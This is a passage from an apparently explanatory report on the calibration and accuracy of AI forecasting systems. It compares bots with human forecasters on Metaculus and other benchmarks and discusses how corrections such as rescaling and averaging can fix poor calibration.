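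A new round with superforecasters would be much more informative. The institute planned one for fall 2026, and Harford wrote in October that it was still gathering human forecasts. On November 19, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement as the evidence for parity. The institute did not seem to have published results from a new round by early December.

### Bots and Pros on the same questions

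Metaculus's tournaments don't need an adjustment for difficulty, because they compare bots and professionals on the same questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analysed the spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots forecast up to 297 scored questions and ten Pros answered 99 of these questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which also meets Good Judgment's objection about people working alone. Each bot had to submit its forecast in the last 90 minutes before the question closed, without seeing what the Pros had said.

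Metaculus picks a team of the ten best bots using only questions that the Pros don't answer. A bot that makes the team by luck is therefore no more likely than any other to be lucky in the comparison with the Pros, which avoids the selection problem on the ForecastBench leaderboard. On a yes-or-no question, each group's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

If $p_{\text{bots}}$ and $p_{\text{Pros}}$ are the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened, the head-to-head score is

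$$H=100\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

The score comparing the bots with the Pros is 100 times the difference between their log scores. Suppose the bots give an event 60% and the Pros give it 75%. If it happens, the score is 100 ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or −22. If it doesn't, the bots gave the outcome 40% and the Pros gave it 25%, so the score is 100 ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or +47. If the Pros are right that such events happen 75% of the time, the bots will average about −5.

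| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The Pros have been ahead in all six tournaments, with a statistically significant lead in three. After the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus saw no clear sign that bots were catching up, but the gap had almost disappeared by the next comparison, in spring 2026. Good Judgment's July article cited Metaculus as reporting a large lead for the Pros in every quarter, but the spring results, published in September, made that claim out of date.

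Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer difference. The interval in the last row is calculated from that p-value, and it is compatible with a lead of around six points for either side. The summer result is also no evidence of progress since the spring, as the p-value for the change is 0.784.

The spring tie depended partly on questions about quantities. The bots averaged −2.5 on the 63 yes-or-no questions and −5.0 on nine multiple-choice questions, but they were ahead by 3.5 on questions asking for a number, such as the price of gasoline in April. Metaculus warns against reading much into such small groups. The yes-or-no figure is still the one to compare with other results on event probabilities, and it is slightly worse for the bots than the overall tie.

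Better models and better software around them each explain some of the improvement. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which search for news, use one standard prompt and combine five forecasts. The best of these came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, behind bots with more elaborate research. Metaculus also ran eight models at two levels of reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher level. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve calibration in Prophet Arena, but the two results can both be right because the Metaculus scores measure accuracy.

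### Individual rankings and the Metaculus Cup

The Pros did better individually than the team result suggests. In spring 2026, they took the first nine places in a combined ranking of people and bots on the shared questions. The bots GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas came tenth and eleventh, just ahead of the last Pro. In the summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

Nearly every Pro beat every bot in a season when the two teams almost tied. The teams were closer than the individuals probably because combining forecasts helped the bots more. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while most teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. The Pros could read one another's forecasts, so their errors were probably more alike and cancelled out less. Adding weak bots doesn't help, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 in the summer.

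The ranking also adds up points across questions, which penalises a bot that leaves some unanswered. Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 spring questions and came fifteenth, although its average score per question would have put it fifth. It may have done better on those 71 questions than it would have on the rest, so ranking by average score isn't fair either.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament open to both people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, 2026, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first and AI systems held five of the top ten places. It also reports that the AI forecasting company Preseen came third in the spring Cup. De Neufville works with Preseen, but describes these as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head comparisons.

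Cup rankings depend on how many questions an entrant answers as well as on skill. In spring 2026, one of Metaculus's simple bots, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. A bot can easily answer every question, while most people answer only a few. A bot's high rank in the Cup is therefore weaker evidence of skill than results from the tournaments against Pros, where both sides answered nearly every question.

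### Are bots and Pros equally well calibrated?

For the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus plotted calibration curves for a team of nine bots and for its ten Pros, using the yes-or-no questions that both teams had answered. It sorted each team's forecasts into fifths. In the Pros' highest fifth, events they gave about an 83% chance happened 72% of the time. In their lowest fifth, none of the events they gave about a 2% chance happened. The bots' probabilities tended to be noticeably too high. For example, events they gave a 29% chance happened only 12% of the time.

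These gaps are uncertain because each point on the curve represents only about 23 of the 113 questions. If 23 events each have an 83% chance, the share that happens has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the Pros' 11-point gap could easily be chance. The bots' 17-point gap at 29% is a little under two standard errors, but it is more convincing because the rest of their curve was off in the same direction.

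The bots kept their forecasts closer to 50% than the Pros did, whether because of preference tuning, weak research or something else. A lean toward Yes fits their results better than too much caution alone, because the events they rated likely happened less often than they forecast. With too much caution alone, those events would have happened more often than forecast. On the five questions where the bots lost most heavily to the Pros, the bots had forecast between 70% and 75%, the Pros had been much lower, and every answer was No.

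A separate check in the same analysis gives stronger evidence of miscalibration, because it doesn't depend on how the events turned out. Metaculus asked for the probabilities that the total value of all cryptocurrencies on a given date would be above $1.5 trillion, above $2 trillion, and between the two. The last two probabilities must add up to the first. On such sets of questions, the Pros' median forecasts added up to 1.02 times the right total, and the bots' to 1.24 times. If the bots gave the first event 50%, for example, the other two came to 62%. The frequencies of the events must add up exactly, so forecasts that fail to add up can't all be calibrated.

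Metaculus also concluded that the bots' forecasts contained less information about the outcomes than the Pros' did. The Pros' average forecast was 36 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No, while the bots' was only 21 points higher. This gap is a reasonable measure of information for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, because it then equals Murphy's discrimination term divided by the uncertainty term, but otherwise it also depends on how extreme the forecasts are. If the Pros had moved all their forecasts halfway to 50%, their gap would have fallen from 36 points to 18 without any loss of information. The bots' caution therefore accounts for some of the difference, and a measure based only on how the forecasts ranked the questions would have been a better test. The bots' forecasts probably were less informative, given that the bots lost by 11.3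 points and the Metaculus bots had trouble finding reliable news.

Metaculus's later evidence is indirect. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a correction fitted to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average. That gain is roughly the bots' calibration error. Its square root is about 0.13, which suggests the bots' probabilities were typically off by something like 13 percentage points. This figure is an average over many bots, including poor ones, so the best were probably better calibrated. The forecasts also predate the tournaments in which bots matched the Pros.

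The evidence for 2026 is mainly opinion. Cassi told the Forecasting Research Institute that it makes no calibration adjustment because current models are already broadly well calibrated, but the institute's account gives no figures for this. De Neufville thinks AI systems are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. Neither project seems to have published a more recent calibration curve for people and AI systems on the same questions, or to have split their scores into calibration and discrimination.

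Judging by the published intervals, the standard deviation of the head-to-head scores across questions fell from about 42 in the second quarter of 2025 to 18 in spring 2026. Either the bots had begun to forecast much more like the Pros or the questions left less room for disagreement. The closer two teams' forecasts are, the less their calibration can differ. But a typical score of 18 still means that one team gave the outcome about 1.2 times the probability the other did, such as 72% against 60%.

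Equal scores don't show that two forecasters are equally well calibrated, because they can tie while making opposite mistakes. Suppose that on one type of question the Pros always say 95%, the bots always say 85%, and 91% of the events happen. The bots' head-to-head score is −11 each time the event happens and +110 each time it doesn't, for an average of −0.2, which is almost exactly the summer result. Yet the Pros' probabilities are 4 points too high and the bots' are 6 points too low. The Pros would also win 91% of the questions and lose the rest by much larger margins. The spring 2026 results show a milder version of this pattern. The Pros won 64% of the questions, and many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This suggests that the Pros are still the more confident team, but it doesn't show which team is better calibrated.

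ForecastBench's index has the same limitation. Harford explains the superforecasters' 68.9 by imagining someone who gives 68.9% to events that all happen and 31.1% to events that never do. This forecaster would separate the two groups perfectly but be about 31 percentage points off on every forecast. Someone who always says 89% or 11%, and whose favored outcome happens 89% of the time in both cases, would have nearly the same index but be perfectly calibrated.

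Metaculus already has the forecasts needed to draw a new calibration curve for bots and Pros, but one season has too few questions to tell us much. With 63 yes-or-no questions sorted into fifths, a perfectly calibrated team whose forecasts covered the whole scale would still have an expected calibration error of about 0.09 by chance. Combining several seasons would reduce the noise, but the bots change so quickly that the curve would mix old and new ones.

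## On which questions are the probabilities least reliable?

A model can be well calibrated on average and still make large errors on particular kinds of question, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to each of 100 political events, of which 90 happen, and to each of 100 sports events, of which 50 happen. In total, 140 of the 200 events happen, which is 70%, so the ECE is zero. But the forecasts are 20 points too low for politics and 20 points too high for sports. The Brier score is 0.21, and changing the forecasts to 90% for politics and 50% for sports would lower it to 0.17. In Murphy's decomposition, this 0.04 difference counts as weak discrimination, because the model gave the same probability to two groups with different frequencies.

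The best-documented weakness is that models give ranges that are too narrow when they forecast quantities. Every model that researchers have tested on a large set of real questions does this. Evidence about differences between topics, very unlikely events and conditional questions is much more limited.

### Differences between topics

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 questions, 25 on each of six topics. They began with about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold and filtered out trivial ones, such as a daily coin flip. Each model forecast every question twice, first from the question and its creation date alone, then with up to ten news snippets from before that date.

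Some of the published scores can't be right. GPT-4.1 answered 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions correctly and has a Brier score of 0.40. If a model is at least 50% confident in each of its answers, a right answer has a squared error of at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so the average can't exceed 0.34. The cause is probably the same confusion as in KalshiBench. In the paper's printed logs, the number beside a "no" answer is sometimes the chance of No and sometimes the chance of Yes.

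The scores for GPT-5 and Claude look more plausible, though the same mistake may affect them. Each cell gives the figure without news first, then the figure with news.

| Topic | GPT-5, ECE | GPT-5, Brier | Claude 3.7, ECE | Claude 3.7, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.12 / 0.21 | 0.12 / 0.15 |
| Politics | 0.17 / 0.12 | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
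| Entertainment | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.19 | 0.23 / 0.27 |
| Finance | 0.20 / 0.14 | 0.26 / 0.23 | 0.31 / 0.30 | 0.31 / 0.31 |
| Technology | 0.23 / 0.30 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.27 / 0.36 | 0.25 / 0.29 |
| Sports | 0.26 / 0.25 | 0.28 / 0.23 | 0.33 / 0.19 | 0.28 / 0.22 |

With only 25 questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.15 to 0.20 by chance. Most of these ECEs are therefore compatible with good calibration, and only the highest, such as Claude's 0.36 on technology, are probably too large to be due to chance. The Brier scores are somewhat more informative, and both models do best on geopolitics. This may be because the geopolitical questions are easier to score well on, not because the models understand geopolitics better. Even a perfect forecaster would score 0.25 on a match between two equal teams, while many geopolitical questions are about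 dramatic events that a cautious forecaster can safely call unlikely.

Li and colleagues also broke down their Polymarket results by topic, though only for Brier scores. Among named topics with at least 20 questions, three of the four Claude models did worst on sports. The fourth, Opus 4.6, did worst on geopolitics, scoring 0.229 on 34 questions where Opus 4.1 had scored 0.102. Because a topic's difficulty can change this much between a model and its successor, these results aren't a good basis for general advice about when to trust forecasts.

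### When news makes a forecast worse

Karkar and Chopra's accuracy figures don't depend on the confidence numbers, so they are a better guide to the effect of news. On finance questions, all four models did better with news, and GPT-4.1 went from 40% to 68%. On entertainment questions, three did worse, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40%. Over all 150 questions, GPT-5 gained about 3 points and the others lost between 2 and 4, but these changes could easily be due to chance.

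The paper names three ways in which news misled the models.

- Recency bias is giving too much weight to the latest headlines. Two days before the deadline, a model gave the S&P 500 share index a 34% chance of being above 6,050. After reading that the index had revisited 6,000, it said 54%. The index did not get there.
- Rumour overweighting is treating speculation as if it were policy. The question was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, and the news said that they might rise. The main text reports that the model switched to "yes", but the log shows "no" both times, with the chance of Yes rising from 12% to 42%. They did not exceed 150%.
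- Definition drift is a change in what the model takes the question to mean. Asked whether MATS applications would open in March, a model first took MATS to be an academic programme and said 58%. The search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, so it switched to that and said 35%. The applications did open in March.

The error in the stock-market case is the least obvious, because the level of the index was useful information. The index had to rise 0.8% within two trading days, and the model estimated the chance of that at 45–55%. If daily changes have a standard deviation of about 1%, the chance is closer to 28%. Karkar and Chopra chose these cases knowing the outcomes and don't count how often each pattern occurs, so the cases show how news can make a forecast worse but not how often it does.

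News can also improve calibration. On the 856 earnings-call markets in *Forecasting Future Language*, GPT-5.1 had an ECE of 0.199 without context. Company news lowered that to 0.139, and adding the transcript of the previous quarter's call lowered it to 0.093. The transcript is directly relevant to the question, whereas the results of a web search on "MATS" may not be.

### Very unlikely events

A benchmark of a few hundred questions is a weak test of forecasts of 1% or below, especially as only some of its questions will receive such forecasts. Suppose a model gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none of them happens. The true rate could still be 1%, because the chance of seeing no events at that rate is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. It could also be 0.1% or far less. By the rule of three, if none of $n$ independent events happens, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about $3/n$.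 Reliably telling a true rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about a thousand independent events.

Giving a 1% probability to events that happen 0.1% of the time overstates their likelihood tenfold but adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score.

In KalshiBench, events that Claude Opus 4.5 called very unlikely happened far more often than it predicted. The error looks larger in *AI4Fire* (2026), a set of wildfire tests, where 29% of the 355 items that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave a fire probability of 10% or less burned. But the test data contained one fire for every two non-fires, a much higher share than in nature, and the prompt didn't include this ratio. A model that based its forecasts on the natural frequency of fires would look badly calibrated on such a sample even if its judgment was good. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying all of a model's odds by one constant, chosen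 so that its average forecast matched the share of items that burned. After this correction, one of GPT-6 Astra's runs had a calibration error small enough to be due to chance.

Errors in forecasts of exactly 0% can't be explained by the choice of sample, because an impossible event should not happen in any sample. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 0% to 44 wildfire items in one version of the test, and 6 of them burned. In another version it gave 0% to 48 items, and 3 burned. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) found a similar problem in forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. DeepSeek answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.193 of a constant base-rate forecast. When the researchers ran the model six times on 150 trials, its forecasts for 21% of them switched between 0% and 100%. Forecasts from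 Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini changed by only about 2 percentage points between runs, and all three models scored better than the base-rate forecast.

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used simulated worlds to overcome the shortage of rare events. They paused a simulation, gave 24 models a written report on its state, and then ran it forward from that point 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of runs in which an event occurs is close to its true probability. In Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, they asked about 940 events with true chances of 5% or less. These chances averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. In FreeCiv, a strategy game about competing civilizations, 300 such events had an average chance of 2%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%.

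These overestimates don't establish poor calibration, because the researchers selected events by their true probability and the models saw only part of each world's state. Suppose half of a set of events have a 1% chance and half have a 19% chance, but nothing the forecaster sees distinguishes them. A perfectly calibrated forecaster gives all of them 10%, which looks ten times too high on the 1% events. A fairer test compares the models with a baseline forecast based on how often the same kind of event occurred in other simulated worlds. This baseline beat 8 of the 24 models in Micropolis and 15 in FreeCiv, so many models had room to improve. More capable models overestimated less in Micropolis. The models also ran at their lowest available reasoning settings, which may have made them look worse.

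Researchers would need thousands of events, grouped by forecast, to measure calibration at the lowest probabilities. Prophet Arena may have enough low forecasts, but its lowest bin, 0% to 10%, combines forecasts of 1% with forecasts of 9%.

### Ranges for quantities

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,000 quantities that news articles reported between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. The models could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025. For each quantity, they gave a range that should contain the outcome with 90% probability, and the study measured how often it did.

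| Model | Share of answers inside the 90% range |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.5% |

No model reached 90%. Chance can't explain the shortfall, because the standard error with 1,000 questions is only about 1.5 points. If forecast errors followed a bell curve, Gemini's ranges would have needed to be about 30% wider to reach 90%, and DeepSeek's almost twice as wide.

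Three models also gave 80% and 95% ranges. They widened their ranges when asked for more certainty, but not enough, and the shortfall was largest at 95%. Large numbers were the hardest, with most models' ranges containing more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but fewer than 65% of those above 100,000. The wording of the request also mattered, and GPT-5.4's ranges contained only 68% of the answers when the prompt didn't specify a probability.

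A model could contain every answer by giving absurdly wide ranges, so Qin and Andriushchenko also used a proper score. For a range from $l$ to $u$ with target probability $1-\alpha$ and outcome $y$, it is

$$S=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each unit by which the outcome misses the range adds 20 to the score. If a forecaster says that inflation will be between 2% and 4% and it turns out to be 5%, the score is 2 for the width of the range plus 20 for the miss, or 22. Raising the upper end slightly always adds the amount of the increase to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 20 times that amount if the outcome is higher still. Raising it therefore improves the expected score until the chance of a higher outcome falls to 5%. The same applies at the lower end, so honest 90% ranges get the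 best expected score. The researchers applied the formula to logarithms so that questions about millions don't outweigh questions about percentages. GPT-5.1 scored clearly better than GPT-5.4 because its ranges were tighter, even though slightly fewer answers fell inside them.

Mistakes in the questions may account for part of the shortfall. A program generated them from news articles, and at least one of the published examples doesn't call for a forecast. It asks how much annual climate finance rich countries have agreed to provide by 2035, which governments had already settled in November 2024. If 5% of the recorded answers were wrong and fell outside any sensible range, a perfectly calibrated model's ranges would contain only about 86% of the recorded answers, which is still more than any of the tested models' ranges contained.

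Lee and colleagues found a related error in real data on measles in US states between 1928 and 1962. They asked 28 models for percentiles of future measles cases. The outcome should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile 25% of the time, but at 20 weeks ahead it did so 82% of the time on average. The forecasts were therefore too low overall, and perhaps also too narrow. The 1,339 forecasting cases are far from independent, because states tend to have outbreaks in the same seasons, but they cover 35 seasons and all 28 models erred in the same direction.

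The good results of Metaculus's bots on numerical questions in spring 2026 don't contradict this, because they measure the bots' accuracy relative to the Pros', not whether the bots' forecast ranges contained the outcome as often as they should have.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Contradictions, like those in the Metaculus bots' cryptocurrency forecasts, reveal errors before the questions resolve. A model might give a party a 50% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks for such contradictions and measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could make from it.

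To work through that example, suppose the model must trade at its own probabilities. A trader who moves the price of an event from $p_0$ to $p_1$ earns $\ln(p_1/p_0)$ dollars if it happens and $\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$ if it doesn't. The trader moves the price of "wins" from 0.50 to a new price $p$ and the price of "doesn't win" from 0.60 to $1-p$. The total profit is

$$\text{party wins: } 2\ln p-\ln(0.5\times0.4)\qquad\text{party loses: } 2\ln(1-p)-\ln(0.5\times0.6)$$

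The two are equal when $p$ is about 0.45, and the profit is then about one cent whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues count any contradiction at least this large as a failure. They ran the checks on questions from Metaculus and Manifold and on others generated from news articles. For five of the ten checks, the table shows the results for OpenAI's o1-mini and the correlation, across a range of older models, between the size of the contradictions and the Brier score. Each cell gives the value for the platform questions first, then the value for the news questions.

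| What must hold | o1-mini's failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| A reworded question gets the same answer | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| "A or B" is at least as likely as either, and no more likely than their sum | 48% / 48% | 0.14 / −0.24 |
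| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |

The last check requires a model that gives a bill a 40% chance of passing, and a court a 50% chance of striking it down if it passes, to give a 20% chance to both happening. Models that did badly on this check also tended to have worse Brier scores. Across all ten checks, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. Part of this relationship arises because better models do better in general, but error rates on the MMLU exam correlated less strongly with Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The individual correlations are rough because they come from so few models, all from 2024 or earlier.

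Making a model's forecasts consistent doesn't seem to make them accurate. The researchers corrected GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by moving contradictory answers to the nearest consistent ones. This reduced contradictions on the checks they corrected for, but did not reliably improve results on the other checks or the Brier score. Passing a check is only weak evidence that the forecasts are right, because a model that says 50% to everything passes the first two checks in the table perfectly.

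### Conditional and long-range questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. These forecasts are useful for decisions but difficult to score. A forecast can't be scored if its condition isn't met, so if 300 questions each have a condition that is 10% likely, only about 30 can be scored. Forecasts of a policy's effect are even harder to score, because nobody can observe both what happens with the policy and what would have happened without it.

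Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters. They plan to have a better measurement within a few months.

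Even a well-calibrated conditional forecast may not answer a causal question. For example, the economy may be more likely to do badly after a Democratic win because a bad economy helped the Democrats to win. One proposal is to have an AI system make a forecast for every combination of the relevant circumstances and then compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast reasonably but feasible for a model. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

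Simulations can show both outcomes, and Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of question. In FreeCiv, they told models one true fact about later events and asked for a new forecast. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than 5 points, models moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the revised forecasts were no better than the originals, and only 7 of the 24 models improved. Most of the error was already in the original forecasts. A forecaster who knew the true probability before the new fact, and then ignored that fact, would have had an average squared error of 0.015, compared with 0.119 for the models.

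Models did better at predicting a simulated epidemic after a vaccination campaign. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. But the prompt included the disease's parameters, and real policies rarely come with a known set of equations. The test also used only four simulated outbreaks, and it scored how well models predicted infections after vaccination, not how well they estimated the vaccine's effect.

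Long-range forecasts have the simpler problem that the results arrive too late. A model that makes a forecast about 2036 will be long obsolete by the time anyone can score the forecast. Good Judgment pointed out earlier in 2026 that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve by 2028, and until then they can check only whether the answers are consistent.

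Forecasts of AI progress may be especially unreliable. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, and AI solved one. Some experts doubt that AI is a special case. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, and the underestimates aren't independent of one another.

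## Can poor calibration be corrected?

Poor calibration can usually be corrected if new questions resemble those used to develop the correction. A formula with two constants can remove more than half of a model's calibration error on familiar kinds of question. The same formula can make forecasts worse on another platform, and it never improves discrimination. Training a model on outcomes can improve both calibration and discrimination, but it costs far more, and its benefits don't always carry over to new settings either.

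### Rescaling the probabilities

The cheapest remedy puts every forecast through a fixed formula. Platt scaling works on the log-odds of a forecast, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

$$\operatorname{logit}(p')=a\,\operatorname{logit}(p)+b$$

With $a=1.5$ and $b=0$, a forecast of 70% has its log-odds of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.847, multiplied by 1.5. The result is 1.271, which corresponds to 78%. Similarly, 30% becomes 22%, while 50% is unchanged. Any $a$ above 1 extremizes the forecasts, and any $a$ below 1 pulls them toward 50%, which corrects overconfidence. (The temperature of 2.5 that corrected the calibration of Anthropic's tuned models on exam questions is equivalent to $a=0.4$.) The constant $b$ corrects a lean toward Yes or No. With $a=1$ and $b=-0.5$, 70% becomes 59% and 30% becomes 21%.

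Because Platt scaling with a positive $a$ only relabels the forecasts, any improvement in the Brier score comes from better calibration.

Extremizing helps an underconfident forecaster and harms an overconfident one. Suppose a forecaster assigns 80% to many events, and extremizing with $a=1.5$ raises each forecast to 89%. If 90% of the events happen, the Brier score improves by 0.010. If only 70% happen, it worsens by 0.026.

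An analyst can choose the values of $a$ and $b$ that give the best log score on resolved questions. If nearly all the forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the standard error of $a$ is about 0.14 with 300 independent questions and 0.34 with 50. With only 50 questions, the analyst often can't tell whether to extremize at all.

### Do models hedge too much?

Alur and colleagues concluded that language models hedge toward 50%, probably because of preference tuning, and built a correction into their AIA Forecaster. They used $a=\sqrt3$, about 1.73, which they took from earlier work on combining forecasts to avoid tuning it to their own benchmark. On ForecastBench questions from July 2024, correcting the average of ten forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The whole gain of 0.0064 must come from the rescaling reducing calibration error. The square root of 0.0064 is 0.08, so the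 uncorrected averages were typically off by at least 8 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the averages were underconfident, but not that preference tuning was the cause. Rescaling also improved the superforecasters' median forecasts on the same questions, with a best $a$ of 1.72, and preference tuning can't explain that because the superforecasters are human. Something about these questions, or about combining several forecasts into one, could explain both results.

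The paper's two examples of hedging are inconclusive. In one, o3 put the base rate of a one-month rise in a bond index at about 61% and lowered its forecast from 62% to 60%. The index rose, but 60% was a sensible forecast. In the other, o3 estimated a 0.13% chance per week that César Cielo's 50-metre freestyle record would fall, then gave the record a 97% chance of surviving the month. The weekly rate implies a 99.4% chance, so o3 did move its forecast toward 50%. But the month included the Paris Olympics, where swimmers are more likely than usual to break records.

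The correction also helped less when it was fitted on a different question set. Platt scaling scored 0.1071 when its constants were fitted on the ForecastBench questions, leaving out each question in turn. It scored 0.1104 when they were fitted on the older question set released by Halawi and colleagues, so about half of the gain remained. Isotonic regression, which can fit any step function that never reverses the order of forecasts, kept only about a seventh of its gain. A more flexible correction can fit the quirks of one question set more closely, and those quirks may be absent from the next.

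In a later test by some of the same researchers, the same $\sqrt3$ correction made forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied it to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search, on ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026, and the Brier score rose from 0.152 to 0.154. One appendix describes the rescaled forecasts as single runs and another describes them as averages, but the starting score is that of a single run. If they were single runs, the two results are compatible, because averages are more likely than single forecasts to need extremizing.

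Developers of forecasting bots disagree about rescaling too. After its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus asked them what others should learn from their experience and received 37 answers. An AI-written summary listed extremizing and similar corrections as "contested", and separately listed advice to avoid overconfidence. Metaculus expects some of the themes to reflect common misperceptions, since few bot makers can run controlled tests. But the developers could all be right about their own bots, because a bot that submits a single overconfident forecast needs $a$ below 1, while one that averages forecasts from several independent researchers may need $a$ above 1.

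### Averaging several forecasts

Asking a model the same question several times and averaging the answers removes random error. If its forecasts on a question vary with variance $v$ between independent runs, the mean of $n$ runs has an expected squared error lower than a single run's by

$$v\left(1-\frac1n\right)$$

Averaging five runs removes 80% of $v$ and averaging ten removes 90%, so more runs add little. Averaging $n$ runs takes $n$ times as many queries as a single run, but it requires no resolved questions.

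Alur and colleagues improved the AIA Forecaster's Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140 by averaging ten runs. Yuan, Alur and colleagues improved GPT-5.1's score from 0.152 to 0.142 in the same way, a much larger gain than any they got from a purely numerical correction. By the formula, these gains correspond to a standard deviation between runs of about 7 percentage points for the AIA Forecaster and 11 for GPT-5.1. Alur and colleagues got practically the same result whether they used the mean, the median, or the mean without the highest and lowest forecasts.

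Having another model combine the runs was often less effective than averaging them. In a separate comparison, unaggregated forecasts scored 0.1199, a model that picked the best of ten forecasts scored 0.1191, and one that merged them scored 0.1168. These models tended to give outlying forecasts too much weight. A supervisor model did better, at 0.1125, when it could search for facts to resolve the disagreements and changed the average only if it was highly confident. Its improvement came from new information, which averaging alone can't provide.

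Averaging can leave forecasts underconfident when the runs use different evidence. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two runs each retrieve a different report that would justify 70%. If the reports are independent, the combined odds are (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1, which is 84%. The average is still 70%, and extremizing it with $a=2$ gives exactly the combined odds. But if both runs retrieved the same report, 70% is already correct, and extremizing would make it too high.

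The right amount of extremizing depends on how much information the runs share. Ten answers based on one news summary share nearly all their information, while agents that search separately, as in the AIA Forecaster, share less. The same principle applies to averaging different models, although adding weak ones eventually makes the forecast worse, as Metaculus found with its bot teams. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias toward Yes that every run shares.

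### Calibrators that read the question

A fixed formula gives every 70% forecast the same correction. Dai and colleagues built a more flexible correction, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, and compared stated and token probabilities to test it. The calibrator is a small language model with about 1 billion parameters. It takes a question and another model's forecast as input and produces a probability distribution over the event's chance of happening. The mean of this distribution is the corrected forecast, and its spread indicates how uncertain that forecast is. The calibrator works with commercial models because it needs only their stated probabilities.

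The team trained the calibrator on 7,824 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved before April 2025. The training targets were the outcome, scored with the log score, and the spread of human forecasts on the question. Outcomes alone can't determine how wide the distribution should be, because a narrow distribution and a wide one with the same mean get the same score. Polymarket has prices instead of individual forecasts, so for its questions the team used the range of prices over time, which measures how much opinion moved rather than how much people disagreed.

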